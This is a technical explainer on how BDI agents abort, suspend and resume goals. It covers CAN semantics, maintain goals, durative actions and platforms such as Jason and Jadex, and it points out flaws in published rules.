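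These rules are an *operational semantics*, which defines a program by specifying each step it can take. Harland and colleagues wrote theirs in CAN, an abstract language meant to capture what existing BDI languages have in common. They left CAN's rules almost unchanged and instead rewrote each plan as a longer CAN program that checks for signals to stop, pause or continue and runs the right cleanup. The 2008 paper used the same approach, on the grounds that major changes to CAN's rules can have unexpected consequences.

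### The parts of CAN

At any moment, a CAN agent has a set of beliefs and a program that it still has to run. Each rule gives the conditions for one step, and the beliefs and program that result from it. The simplest programs are actions, changes of belief (+b adds the belief b, and −b deletes it) and tests (?b fails if the agent does not believe b). A programmer can combine them in these ways:

| Written | What the agent does |
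|---|---|
| P ; Q | Runs P, then Q |
| P ‖ Q | Runs P and Q in parallel, and fails if either fails |
| P ▷ Q | Runs P, and runs Q only if P fails |
| c : P | Runs P if c is true, and fails otherwise |
| c :: P | Waits until c is true, then runs P |
| Goal(s, f, P) | Runs P until s is true (success) or f is true (failure), and starts P again if it ends with neither true |

(The two earlier papers write the waiting guard with a single colon.)

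In CAN, the assistant's goal of getting clearance looks like this, where *nil* is the empty program:

```
Goal( positive, negative,
      send request; responded :: nil; ?positive; +clear )
```

The assistant sends the request, waits until it believes the manager has responded, tests whether the response was positive, and records that Alice has clearance. If the response is negative, the goal fails.

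This goal's success condition is "positive", so the goal ends as soon as the assistant believes "positive", and the assistant never reaches the step that records "clear". That does no harm here, but it matters if Alice gets a promotion and the assistant switches to the plan for senior employees. That plan registers a form, which makes "clear" true but not "positive". When the plan ends, the goal has neither succeeded nor failed, so under CAN's rules the assistant starts again and registers the form repeatedly. Making "clear" the success condition would fix this. In the published run of this case, the assistant registers the form once and submits the paper, so the prototype evidently does not follow the printed goal exactly.

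When a goal's success or failure condition becomes true, the Goal construct discards the rest of its program and everything nested inside it, including any lower plan that still has to clean up. Plain CAN therefore drops goals without the cleanup that aborting them requires.

### The 2007 rules for aborting

Thangarajah and colleagues added the construct FAb(P, PF, PA) in 2007. The agent runs the program P. If P fails, the agent runs the failure method PF, and if the agent has to abort P, it runs the abort method PA. The clearance plan becomes FAb(send request; wait for response; test response, nil, withdraw request).

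CAN has no built-in way to look up which plans are running below a given plan, so the rewritten program records this in the agent's beliefs. Whenever a FAb construct starts, the agent creates a new number and puts it in front of the list that belongs to the construct above. If the submission plan has the list [42, 1], the clearance plan inside it might get [52, 42, 1]. The list works as an address in the goal-plan tree, since removing numbers from the front gives the addresses of everything above. (The papers call it a context, which has nothing to do with a plan's context condition.)

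Two conditions use these addresses:

- The agent *should abort* v if it has decided to abort v or anything above v.
- The agent *should abort v now* if it should abort v and nothing below v is active.

The agent then runs the following program in place of FAb(P, PF, PA):

```
mark v active;
Goal( v is not active,
      should abort v now, or v has failed,
      (P; mark v inactive) ▷ mark v failed )
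▷ ( ((?should abort v; PA) ▷ PF); mark v inactive; fail )
```

If P succeeds, the agent marks v inactive, which makes the Goal construct succeed, and the last line never runs. If P fails, the agent marks v as failed, which makes the Goal construct fail. The last line then runs the failure method, because the agent should not abort v. If the agent has to abort v, the Goal construct discards P and the last line runs the abort method. After either method, the program ends with *fail*, which reports the plan's failure to the goal above.

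Suppose Alice aborts the submission while the assistant is waiting for her manager. The assistant should abort both [42, 1] and [52, 42, 1], but only [52, 42, 1] immediately, since the submission plan still has an active plan below it. The assistant withdraws the clearance request and marks the clearance plan inactive. The submission plan then has nothing active below it, so the assistant cancels the paper number. The condition "nothing below v is active" is enough to make the abort methods run from the bottom up.

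Goals need similar treatment, because the ordinary Goal construct would discard a plan as soon as the goal succeeded or failed. The 2007 version moves the goal's success and failure conditions into a parallel branch. When either becomes true, that branch marks the goal's program for aborting, so the abort methods run before the program is discarded.

The paper's formal definition lists the abort method before the failure method, while the rest of the paper reverses the order. An implementer who missed this slip could build an agent that withdraws the clearance request after the manager has refused it, and leaves the request pending when Alice cancels.

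A more serious problem arises when an abort method uses a plan that has its own abort method. Suppose the assistant is aborting the submission plan and treats "withdraw the request" as a goal, and the plan for that goal has its own abort method. The new plan gets an address below the submission plan, so according to the definitions the assistant should abort the new plan too. It should do so immediately, since nothing below the new plan is active, and would therefore drop the plan before sending the withdrawal. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that nothing aborts an abort method, but their rules do not enforce this. The rules work if the cleanup uses only simple plans without FAb constructs. Otherwise, the agent should give cleanup plans an address outside the part of the tree that it is aborting.

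### The 2008 rules for suspending

For suspension, the agent has to be able to stop a plan between any two steps and continue from there. The 2008 version puts a waiting guard in front of each step, so that the step runs only while the plan is active. Alongside the plan, the agent runs a second program that does the following:

1. Wait until it is time to suspend the plan.
2. Run the suspend method and mark the plan suspended.
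3. Wait until it is time to resume the plan.
4. Run the resume method and remove the mark.

A goal's success and failure conditions also count only while the goal is active.

The 2007 and 2008 versions can't be combined without changes, because the 2007 version stops a program by making the failure condition of a Goal construct true, and the 2008 version ignores failure conditions during a suspension. If Alice aborted a suspended goal, the abort would have no effect until she resumed it.

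### Signals in the combined version

In the combined version, the agent's deliberation adds the signal suspend(v), resume(v) or abort(v) to its beliefs. The rules do not cover how the agent reaches this decision. Here v is the address of a goal or a plan. In the published example, the submission goal has the address 2.1, the submission plan 3.2.1, the clearance goal 4.3.2.1 and the clearance plan 5.4.3.2.1.

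The agent also records which goals and plans are active, suspended or failed. From these records and the signals it works out several further conditions:

| Condition | When it is true of v |
|---|---|
| to_abort | There is an abort signal for v or anything above it, or an in-condition there is false |
| to_suspend | There is a suspend signal, without a resume signal, for v or anything above it |
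| pause | to_abort or to_suspend is true |
| ready | pause is false and v is not suspended |
| Abort condition | to_abort is true and v has no active children |
| Suspend condition | pause is true, and either there is a suspend signal for v or v's parent is suspended |
| Resume condition | There is a resume signal for v, or v is suspended, its parent is not, and there is no suspend signal for v |

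A single signal for the submission goal makes "ready" false for everything below it at once, which stops all ordinary steps. Cleanup then proceeds down the tree when suspending, because each goal or plan waits until the agent has marked its parent suspended, and up the tree when aborting, because each one waits until its children are inactive.

A false in-condition has the same effect as an abort signal, even during a suspension. If Alice's web session expires while the plan for her registration form is suspended, the plan ends before any resume method can run.

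### The rewritten plan

Each plan P with address v becomes two goals that run in parallel, one to carry out the plan and one to watch for suspension:

```
mark v active;
(
  ( Goal( v is not active,
          abort condition, or v has failed,
          (P with guards; mark v inactive) ▷ mark v failed )
    ▷ ( abort method or failure method; mark v inactive; fail ) )
‖
  Goal( v is not active,
        false,
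        (suspend condition or resume condition) ::
            ( suspend condition: mark v suspended; suspend method,
              resume condition:  unmark v; resume method );
        fail )
)
```

The first goal closely resembles the 2007 version. "P with guards" is the original plan with "ready(v) ::" in front of every step, as in the 2008 version. If the assistant suspends the clearance plan just before it sends the request, the guard holds back the request until Alice resumes the goal.

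The second goal waits for a signal, then runs the suspend or resume method and fails by design. The Goal construct restarts any program that ends too early, so the agent waits again for the next signal. This goal succeeds only when the plan is no longer active, so it lasts as long as the plan does.

Apart from the added guards, the result is an ordinary CAN program. Harland and colleagues point out that a compiler could produce such programs automatically for any language with event-condition-action rules, so the language would not need to be extended. However, the program becomes much larger. A goal with one plan typically gains three goals and three plans, although most of them do nothing unless the agent stops or pauses something.

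The rules as printed have a flaw that affects every suspend method. After the assistant suspends the clearance plan, the plan's suspend condition stays true because the goal above it is still suspended and the original signal is still there. When the second goal restarts, the condition triggers the suspend method again. Alice's manager would keep receiving withdrawals for as long as the paper was on hold. Deleting the suspend signal wouldn't help, because the submission goal's resume condition would then become true and the assistant would resume the paper.

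The 2008 version doesn't have this problem because its second program waits for resumption after running the suspend method once. The combined version could avoid it by making the suspend condition true only of goals and plans that are not already suspended. The resume condition needs to be true only of those that are suspended, or a lasting resume signal could make a resume method repeat in the same way.

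The combined version also protects cleanup less than the 2007 version did. If the submission deadline passes while the assistant is waiting for clearance, the submission goal's failure condition becomes true and the Goal construct discards the submission plan at once. Neither the abort methods nor the failure methods run, so the paper number and the request remain.

### Aborting a suspended goal

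Suppose Alice has put her paper on hold and now decides to give it up. The assistant has suspended the submission goal, the clearance goal, the tracking goal and the plan for each. It aborts them as follows:

1. It adds an abort signal for the submission goal, which makes "to_abort" true of all three goals and all three plans. None of them is ready, so no ordinary step runs.
2. The clearance and tracking plans have no active children, so their abort conditions become true. The assistant runs the clearance plan's abort method, which withdraws the request. The tracking plan has no abort method.
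3. The assistant marks both plans inactive. The abort conditions of the clearance and tracking goals become true, and both goals end.
4. The submission plan now has no active children. The assistant runs its abort method, which cancels the paper number.
5. The submission goal ends.

The order is the same as for a goal that is not suspended, because a suspended plan still counts as active. So the submission plan must wait for the suspended plans below it to clean up.

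The abort can proceed during the suspension because the guards don't apply to it. A rewritten goal fails if "ready" and its ordinary failure condition are both true, or if its abort condition is true, whether or not "ready" is. The actions in an abort method have no "ready" guards either. If they did, the withdrawal would wait for the clearance plan to become ready, which can't happen while the assistant is aborting it.

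The withdrawal in the second step is redundant because, as Harland and colleagues note, the assistant already did this part of the cleanup when it suspended the plan. But the withdrawal is an action in their formal example, and CAN performs an action whenever the program reaches it, so the assistant withdraws the request twice in the published run.

Cleanup must therefore be safe to repeat. CAN offers a simple way to do this, which is to write the withdrawal as a goal:

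```
Goal( withdrawn, false, withdraw request; +withdrawn )
```

The first time, the assistant withdraws the request and records the belief "withdrawn". The second time, the goal's success condition is already true, so the goal ends before the assistant does anything. The resume method has to delete this belief when it sends a new request, or the assistant will not withdraw the new request if Alice changes her mind again.

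An abort method that checked existing beliefs instead would still have sent the second withdrawal in the published run, because the assistant continues to believe "requested" after it has withdrawn the request. Programmers therefore have to write cleanup actions that update the beliefs later cleanup relies on.

### Parallel branches

In plain CAN, when one branch of a parallel program fails, the whole program fails and the other branch disappears. The clearance branch could disappear this way, along with the abort method that would have withdrawn the request.

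The 2007 version prevents this by rewriting parallel programs. Each branch gets its own address. A branch that fails marks the other branch for aborting and then ends as if it had succeeded, so CAN does not discard the other branch. After both have ended, the parallel program checks for these marks and fails if it finds one.

For example, when Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results, the tracking branch marks the clearance branch for aborting and ends. The assistant withdraws the request, the clearance branch ends, and the check then makes the submission plan fail.

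The combined version uses CAN's ordinary rule for parallel programs. If the tracking goal fails, the assistant loses the clearance branch, and the request stays with the manager. Harland and colleagues leave this case to future work because a branch such as G1 ▷ G2 can still succeed after the agent aborts G1.

The ordinary rule also causes a problem when Alice aborts the entire submission. Every rewritten plan fails after its abort method has run. The tracking plan has no abort method, so it ends almost immediately and its goal fails. CAN's rules then allow the assistant to discard the clearance branch before it has withdrawn the request. Whether this happens depends on the order of the assistant's steps across the two branches, which the rules don't specify. The 2007 method of letting each branch end as if it had succeeded would solve this problem too.

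### The prototype and its published runs

Harland and colleagues built a prototype called Orpheus in about 1,100 lines of Prolog. It contains the program that rewrites plans, a general interpreter for CAN, and some code specific to Alice's paper. In each cycle, it processes new events, checks whether to abort, suspend or resume any goals, and then takes one step in each parallel branch. They describe it as a tool for exploring the mechanisms, not a new programming language.

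They published summaries of its runs on a normal submission and five scenarios. The table compares the cleanup in the five scenarios with the methods the article lists for each plan.

| Scenario | Listed methods | Published run |
|---|---|---|
| Alice aborts the submission | Withdraw the request, cancel the number | The same |
| Alice suspends it | Withdraw the request | Withdraws the request, cancels the number |
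| Alice resumes it | Send a new request | Sends nothing |
| Alice aborts it while suspended | Withdraw the request, cancel the number | The same, though it had done both during the suspension |
| Alice gets a promotion | Withdraw the request | The same |

The runs for aborting and for the promotion support the design, but the runs that involve suspension do not, because in those runs the prototype apparently uses the plans' abort methods and suspends the lower goals first.

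According to the commentary on the run in which Alice resumes the paper, none of the suspended plans has a resume method, although the article's table lists one for the clearance plan. The assistant therefore waits for an answer to a request it has withdrawn. A positive answer arrives two steps later, but only because Harland and colleagues included the manager's approval in the test input. A real manager would have had nothing to approve, and the assistant would have kept waiting.

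The article's worked example contains another inconsistency. It gives "send clearance request" as the clearance plan's suspend method, which would make the assistant ask for clearance when Alice puts the paper on hold. The table of methods has "cancel clearance request", which matches the informal procedure and is clearly what Harland and colleagues intended.

The scenarios also cover only a small part of what can happen. In all five, the first interruption comes just after the assistant has sent the clearance request. Harland and colleagues stress that a decision to abort or suspend may come at any point, but no published run shows Alice interrupting before the request goes out or after the manager has approved it. The runs don't show different orders of steps in the parallel branches either. In the run where Alice aborts the submission, the tracking branch ends in success, so the assistant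 keeps the clearance branch and withdraws the request.

### Proofs and model checking

Harland and colleagues did not prove any properties of their rules. They say proofs would have made the article much longer and list them as future work.

Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, extended CAN and proved three theorems about closely related rules for when an agent gives up a goal. One is that if an agent starts with no goals that it believes it has already achieved or can no longer achieve, it will have none after any cycle, whatever happens around it. Another is that when a plan is blocked, the agent considers an alternative for a higher goal only if it has no way to continue with the subgoals below. For example, if an agent wants to quench its thirst and the shop has no soda, it should buy water instead of waiting for a delivery.

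These theorems are about dropping goals, and they don't carry over directly to aborting. An agent with cleanup methods has to keep some record of a goal after it has stopped wanting it, or the abort methods would disappear with the goal. A proof for the combined version would have to establish different properties, such as these:

- If the agent aborts a plan that has started, it runs the plan's abort method exactly once.
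- It never runs a plan's abort method while anything below the plan is active.
- It takes no ordinary step in a suspended plan.
- Every abort comes to an end, provided that the abort methods do.

The first property does not hold for the printed rules, because the agent may discard a parallel branch that has not cleaned up. Trying to prove the property would probably have exposed the problem. Something similar happened with rules that connect an agent's goals to its commitments to other agents. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* proves such rules correct and also identifies gaps and errors in the rules that Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith had presented at a 2012 workshop.

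An alternative to writing proofs by hand is model checking, in which a program explores all the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a given property. It is good at finding errors that occur only when parallel branches take their steps in a particular order. Archibald and colleagues translated CAN's rules into bigraphs, a mathematical notation for systems whose parts are nested and linked. Their software generates the states an agent can reach and passes them to model checkers such as PRISM. For the drone that has to fetch an object, they expressed properties about whether its intention ends in success or failure. Since the rewritten plans are almost ordinary CAN programs, the same method should be able to check the order of cleanup if somebody adds the waiting guard.

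A model of CAN can reveal mistakes in the general rules, but a designer also needs to know whether a particular agent's cleanup methods are right. Some tools check the agent's actual program, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because such tools exist for them. It describes Agent Java PathFinder, which can exhaustively check programs in the BDI language Gwendolen before they run, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down. The properties it checks can refer to the agent's beliefs, for example that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

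A designer could check that whenever Alice aborts the submission, her assistant eventually believes that no clearance request is pending. This would catch a missing abort method or one that runs too early, but not a withdrawal that the assistant believes it has sent and the manager never receives.

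## Maintenance goals and actions that take time

Alice's submission goal ends once the assistant has submitted the paper, and every action in its plans happens in a single step. A mobile robot, by contrast, has to keep its battery charged for as long as it operates, and one of its actions may be a 15-minute drive. Stopping such a robot raises new questions about what it means to suspend a goal that never ends and what happens to an action still under way.

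### Perform, achieve and maintain goals

In their 2011 paper, Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish three main types of goal:

- A *perform* goal is to carry out a task, such as searching an area. It succeeds when one of its plans runs to the end.
- An *achieve* goal is to bring about a state, such as a survivor being at the base. The agent checks for that state while a plan is running and again afterwards. If a plan runs to the end without bringing about the state, the agent looks for another plan.
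- A *maintain* goal is to keep a condition true, such as the battery having enough charge.

An agent that receives the same perform goal three times will search the area three times, but if it receives the same achieve goal three times, carrying the survivor to the base once may be enough.

A maintain goal causes no activity while its condition holds. If the condition becomes false, the agent adopts a *recovery goal* to make it true again. If the agent can predict that the condition is about to become false, it adopts a *preventative goal* instead. Both are achieve goals, so their plans can have abort and suspend methods.

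Harland and colleagues (2013) give the example of a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 10 percent or more. The recovery goal is to reach 30 percent, and the preventative goal is to reach 60 percent. The gap between 10 and 30 percent is useful because a rover that stopped charging at 10 percent would have to start again almost immediately. They also treat perform goals as achieve goals whose success condition is that a plan has finished.

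### Four states

Thangarajah and colleagues place every goal in one of four states. A *Pending* goal is one that the agent has yet to start on. Only maintain goals can be *Waiting*, which means that the agent is monitoring the condition and has no reason to act. (The 2013 account calls this state Monitoring.) An *Active* goal is one the agent is working on, and a *Suspended* goal is on hold. The effect of an order to abort or suspend depends on the state and the type of goal:

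| State | Type of goal | Abort | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Any | Drop the goal | Put it on hold |
| Waiting | Maintain | Drop the goal | Put it on hold and stop monitoring the condition |
| Active | Perform or achieve | Run the abort methods, then drop the goal | Run the suspend methods and keep the plan |
| Active | Maintain | Abort the recovery or preventative subgoal, then drop the goal | Abort the subgoal, then put the goal on hold |
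| Suspended | Perform or achieve | Run the abort methods of any plan, then drop the goal | No further effect |
| Suspended | Maintain | Drop the goal | No further effect |

A suspended goal cannot resume in a more advanced state than it was in before the suspension. For example, if the agent suspends a Pending goal, it has to consider the goal again before it can start work on it.

The agent drops a Waiting goal without cleanup because no plan is running, but earlier recovery plans may have left effects that still need cleanup. For example, a robot's first recharging plan might reserve a charging bay for the whole day. If somebody aborts the battery goal that afternoon, while the battery is full, no abort method runs and the bay stays reserved. The recharging plan should therefore release the bay at the end of each visit.

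A goal accepts commands while the agent is choosing or running a plan for it, pursuing a recovery subgoal, or keeping the goal on hold. It accepts none while its abort, suspend or resume methods are running, or while the agent is aborting a recovery subgoal or cleaning up old plans before a restart.

This matters more for a robot than for an office assistant, because a robot's resume method may involve movement. In the 2011 example, the rescue robot Alpha has to drive back to the sector where it stopped searching. Thangarajah and colleagues make this drive the first step of the resumed plan, so an operator can still abort or suspend the search on the way. If the drive were in a resume method, the operator would have to wait for Alpha to arrive before doing either.

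The life-cycle specifies which state changes are possible, and the agent deliberates to choose among them. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* narrows the choice with a model called GROVE, which satisfies a published set of rationality postulates. Everything a GROVE agent can do is also possible under the 2013 life-cycle.

### Suspending a maintain goal that is already at work

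When an agent suspends an achieve goal, it normally keeps its place in the goal's plan. But under the 2011 rules, when an agent suspends a maintain goal while restoring the goal's condition, it aborts the recovery subgoal. For example, if an operator suspends Alpha's battery goal while Alpha is driving to the charger, Alpha aborts the trip. When the goal resumes, it returns to the Waiting state and Alpha checks the battery again.

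Thangarajah and colleagues do not argue for this rule, but there are good reasons for it. The recovery subgoal exists only because the condition was false. Somebody may have changed the battery during the pause, making the trip unnecessary. If the condition is still false, the agent adopts a new recovery subgoal as soon as it resumes monitoring, so keeping the old one could leave it with two.

The agent usually loses little progress by deleting the plan. If Alpha has charged its battery from 10 to 50 percent, the charge remains after the agent deletes the plan. A new plan can also start from Alpha's current position, whereas the old one may contain a route from somewhere else.

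The rule works less well when recovery depends on other people. Suppose Alice's assistant has to keep at least 500 dollars in her travel budget, and its recovery plan is to apply to the finance office and wait two weeks. If Alice suspends the goal on the thirteenth day, the assistant withdraws the application and has to start again with a new one when she resumes the goal.

The 2013 account allows for this by suspending the recovery subgoal along with its maintain goal. On resumption, the agent can continue with the subgoal or abort it and return to monitoring. However, the formal rules give the resumed subgoal an empty plan, so the agent has to plan again. It continues from where it stopped only if the planning procedure happens to return the unfinished part of the old plan.

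The printed rules also mishandle the other option, returning the maintain goal to monitoring. This is supposed to abort the subgoal, but the subgoal has a rule that reactivates it whenever its parent is reactivated. If the condition is still false, the agent continues with the old subgoal and adopts a second one, a duplication that the 2011 rule avoids.

### Alpha's battery

Alpha can operate for four hours on a full battery. Its maintenance goal is to keep its remaining charge, in minutes of operation, above the time it needs to return to the base. Alpha has just brought a survivor to the base and has 30 minutes of charge left. The sector where it stopped searching is at least 15 minutes away.

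If the journey takes 15 minutes each way, Alpha will arrive with 15 minutes of charge and need all of it to get back, so the condition would become false on arrival. Alpha predicts this, suspends the search again and recharges first. Without the prediction, it would have driven there and back for half an hour without searching anything.

Now suppose an operator wants the search finished quickly and suspends the battery goal before Alpha leaves:

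| Minutes since leaving | What Alpha is doing | Charge left (minutes) | Time needed to return (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaving the base | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | Starting to search | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | Still searching | 5 | 15 |
| 30 | Standing still | 0 | 15 |

The battery keeps draining, but the agent no longer compares the charge with the return time, because it responds to a false condition only when the goal is Waiting. If the operator resumes the goal after 25 minutes, Alpha immediately adopts the recovery goal, sets off for the base and stops ten minutes before reaching it.

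A reconsideration condition could bring the goal back earlier, for example when the charge is no more than five minutes above the return time, which would happen 12.5 minutes into the journey. But the agent would then have to monitor almost the same condition as before, so suspending the goal would achieve very little. If the operator only wants more time for searching, leaving the goal in place and accepting a smaller margin would be safer.

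Harland and colleagues avoid the problem in a scenario where the rover stays out overnight. The rover suspends its two scientific goals at dusk and resumes them at dawn, but it keeps the battery goal running because that goal is critical to its health. Keeping it running is the designer's choice, since the published rules for the battery goal include the standard rule that lets the agent suspend any goal. A designer would have to remove that rule to guarantee that monitoring continues. Harland and colleagues also assume that emergency programming outside the agent takes over if the charge becomes critically low.

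Neither version of the life-cycle helps decide whether the search or the battery should come first. In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, a two-page summary of the work, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues list resource management among the subjects they leave out.

An operator can also accidentally stop the monitoring by suspending only the recharging subgoal. The maintain goal remains Active while it waits for the subgoal to finish, and nothing triggers a second response, so the battery can run flat while the goal appears to be working.

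Aborting the subgoal is worse, because under the 2013 rules the agent drops a maintain goal if its recovery subgoal fails or is aborted. An operator who cancels one trip to the charger by aborting the subgoal therefore ends the battery monitoring permanently. To cancel only that trip, the operator should abort the plan rather than the subgoal, so that the agent looks for another way to recharge. The rule for failure also seems too drastic, because the agent should keep monitoring its battery even if a blocked road stops it from reaching the charger.

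### When an action takes time

Alpha's battery goal works only if the agent can check the battery while Alpha is moving. In the life-cycle rules, changes to goals take precedence over plan steps, but an action is still a single step. If the program treats the drive to a sector as one action and waits for it to finish, the agent checks nothing for 15 minutes.

Dennis and Fisher, in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages* (2014), describe the usual workaround. The programmer writes an action that only starts a movement, then a step that waits until the agent believes it has arrived. They had used this approach for a simulated spacecraft exploring asteroids. While the spacecraft followed its path, the agent could respond to a faulty thruster by changing fuel lines. However, if the thrusters failed completely, separate plans had to recognise the problem, drop the goal and tell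 the control system to stop the manoeuvre. Nothing connected these plans to the movement, so a programmer could easily write the movement and forget to write the plans for stopping it.

Their proposal is to put this information in the description of the action. Besides a precondition and the effects to record on success, the description has three conditions for ending the action:

- The *success condition* is true when the action has finished and worked.
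- The *failure condition* is true when the action has finished but has not worked.
- The *abort condition* is true when the action is still running and the agent should stop it.

An action with a duration can therefore fail in two ways. If the action is already over, the agent only has to decide what to do next. If it is still running, the agent first has to stop it, so any action with an abort condition also needs an *abort action*.

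When the agent starts a long action, it moves the goal to Suspended and continues with its other work, including monitoring the three conditions. What it does next depends on which becomes true:

- On success, it makes the goal Active, records the action's effects and continues with the plan.
- On failure, it discards the plan and makes the goal Pending, so that it can plan again or give up.
- If the abort condition becomes true, it makes the goal Active and replaces the rest of the plan with two steps: run the abort action, then fail. It then looks for another plan.

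Dennis and Fisher illustrate this with a wheeled robot whose damaged motors make it drive in a curve. At one check it is 0.71 units from its target, and at the next it is 0.72 units away. This meets the abort condition, which is that the robot is moving away from its target, so the agent stops the motors. Without that condition, the agent would have had to wait for the robot to stop by itself.

### Stopping a robot that is carrying a box

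Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box 20 metres from a shelf to a packing bench. Its plan is to lift the box, drive to the bench and put the box down. A designer could describe the drive as follows:

| Part of the description | Drive to the bench |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is holding the box and the aisle is clear |
| Success condition | The wheels have stopped and the robot is at the bench |
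| Failure condition | The wheels have stopped and the robot is somewhere else |
| Abort condition | The wheels are turning and somebody is in the aisle |
| Abort action | Brake until the wheels stop |

After 12 metres, a worker steps into the aisle. The abort condition becomes true, and the agent replaces the rest of the plan with a braking action followed by failure. Braking also takes time, so the agent suspends the goal again until the wheels have stopped. The plan then fails, and the agent looks for another plan.

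The robot now stands in the aisle with a box in its gripper. The abort action has dealt with the drive but not with the earlier lift. If the agent chooses the same plan again, the robot will first try to lift a box it is already holding. The plan therefore still needs a failure method that puts the box somewhere safe, or the designer has to provide a second plan that starts with the box in the gripper. Dennis and Fisher's rules do not run failure methods, so they would have to be combined with the methods attached to plans.

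The lift needs a different abort action from the drive. Switching off the wheels brings the robot to rest, but switching off the arm might drop the box on somebody's foot. The arm should hold the box still or lower it slowly. (An emergency stop that cuts the power is a separate safeguard.)

Orders from a person also cause problems if a designer adds these rules to the 2013 life-cycle without other changes. If the operator aborts the delivery goal while the robot is driving, the agent starts the goal's abort method, but nothing makes the robot brake first, because braking depends on the action's abort condition. If the abort method begins by putting the box down, the robot may try to put it down while moving.

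The designer can avoid this by treating the order as a stop request and adding it to the drive's abort condition. Dennis and Fisher also describe an optional rule that aborts the whole goal once the abort action has finished. With both changes, the robot brakes first and deals with the box afterwards.

An order to suspend the goal has no immediate effect. The life-cycle allows the agent to suspend a Pending, Waiting or Active goal, but this goal is already Suspended because the robot is driving. At best, the agent keeps the order among its beliefs and obeys it when the robot reaches the bench. An operator's screen that showed the goal as "suspended" would also be dangerously misleading. The life-cycle would be better with separate states for a goal waiting for its own action and a goal that somebody has paused.

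Dennis and Fisher's rules also don't cover long cleanup. Suppose the abort method is to carry the box 12 metres back to the shelf. The rules start a long action only from an Active goal, but this goal is being aborted and accepts no commands, so the rules provide no way to monitor the return journey or call it off. As with cleanup that waits for a reply, the abort method should hand the journey over to a new goal.

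### Time limits and failed stops

Dennis and Fisher also let a designer set a time limit on actions. By default, an action that exceeds the limit counts as failed, and the goal becomes Pending. This is risky for a physical action such as driving, because the agent starts planning again while the wheels may still be turning. Dennis and Fisher also allow the limit to be part of the action's abort condition, which is where it belongs for a drive, because the agent then brakes before it does anything else.

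The abort action can have its own time limit. In Dennis and Fisher's example, the wheeled robot should stop within half a second. If the motors are still running after that, the abort action has failed, which they call catastrophic. Yet their rules treat this like any other failure. The agent records it, makes the goal Pending and considers a new plan. A robot that cannot stop needs a response outside the ordinary planning cycle, such as an alarm or a separate circuit that cuts the motors.

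An agent can also monitor a long action with a maintain goal, which can respond when the abort condition is true or when the agent predicts that it soon will be. The warehouse robot could then start braking when a worker walks towards the aisle. The agent drops this maintain goal when the drive ends. Suspending it earlier would disable the trigger for braking, much as suspending Alpha's battery goal disables the return to base.

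### What researchers have implemented

Both accounts of the goal life-cycle come with a version of Orpheus, the Prolog prototype. Thangarajah and colleagues ran it on Alpha's search, and Harland and colleagues used it for the Mars rover. These runs show that the agent can move goals between states in a sensible order. They are weaker evidence about cleanup during a pause, because the 2013 rules leave out suspend and resume methods.

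Dennis and Fisher had not implemented their rules in 2014. Six years later, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* reported that no formal implementation yet monitored individual actions for failure. It proposed building one in the BDI language Gwendolen, and it also proposed a life-cycle for actions. An action starts as functional, becomes suspect if it begins to fail, and is deprecated after repeated failures. The agent then repairs the plans that use it.

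The paper's first sketch of the monitoring procedure shows why Dennis and Fisher's separate conditions are useful. While an action is running, the procedure compares the current situation with the action's expected result and declares failure if they differ. A rover halfway to its destination would fail this test, although nothing is wrong.

The first implementation came soon after. *Implementing Durative Actions with Failure Detection in Gwendolen* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) extends Gwendolen so that the agent keeps reasoning while an action runs, and demonstrates the extension in a simple case study.

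Stringer's doctoral thesis, *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (2025), added a log that records how each action ended and how the agent's beliefs changed. An inspection robot's log, for instance, can show whether a movement succeeded, failed or had to be aborted. If an action's failure rate exceeds a set threshold, the agent infers from the log what the action now does. A planner then looks for a sequence of actions to replace it in the agent's plans.

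In simulations, this increased the number of agents that completed their missions by an average of 55 percent, after failures had affected every available action. The result supports learning from failed actions but is less informative about stopping safely, because a simulated patrol robot has no load to put down when it halts between two waypoints.

Replacing actions could also make existing cleanup wrong. If a planner replaces one long drive with two short ones, an abort method written for the original route may send the robot to the wrong place. A system that repairs its own plans therefore has to check their abort methods too. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* recommends verifying repaired plans again and warns that learning from failure is unsuitable where failure is dangerous, as with a drone. It considers a controlled stop safer than an attempt to recover in such cases.

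Other BDI languages handle time in different ways. According to Stringer's survey, activities in Brahms have explicit durations, and researchers have used it to simulate the work of air traffic controllers and Apollo astronauts. AgentSpeak(RT) lets a programmer give goals deadlines and priorities, while GOAL has timers that can prompt an agent to act. These features help an agent decide what to do and when, but a delivery deadline, for example, does not specify how a robot should stop while it is holding a box in its gripper.

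## What BDI programming platforms provide

The CAN rules specify how an agent with cleanup methods should behave, but none of the six existing platforms that Harland and colleagues compared has the full set of these methods. All six let a programmer stop a goal, but according to the comparison, only SPARK has an abort method and none has suspend or resume methods. Programmers have to write the missing parts themselves.

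### From PRS to Jason

Many BDI platforms go back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and others developed in the 1980s. According to Bordini and colleagues, its successor, the Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System (dMARS), ran several significant applications. In 1996, Anand Rao condensed the design into a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L). Jason, one of the best-known BDI platforms today, runs an extended version of it.

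In AgentSpeak, the trigger `+!g` means that the agent has adopted the goal g. Rao's grammar also allowed `-!g`, for the deletion of a goal, but Rao never defined what it meant. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) reports no sign of such a notion in dMARS. Jason's developers used `-!g` to handle failure. When a plan for g fails, Jason generates the event `-!g`, and a plan with that trigger, called a goal-deletion plan, can clean up.

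### Six platforms compared

The table shows where cleanup code goes on each platform. It follows the comparison by Harland and colleagues, except for the Jadex entries, which follow the text of their article because their table contradicts it.

| Platform | Cleanup after a failure | Cleanup after an abort | Suspending and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason | Goal-deletion plan | The same plan, if the programmer makes the goal fail | Commands, no cleanup methods |
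| Jadex | The plan's *failed* method | The plan's *aborted* method | Yes, no cleanup methods |
| JACK | Failure method | None | None |
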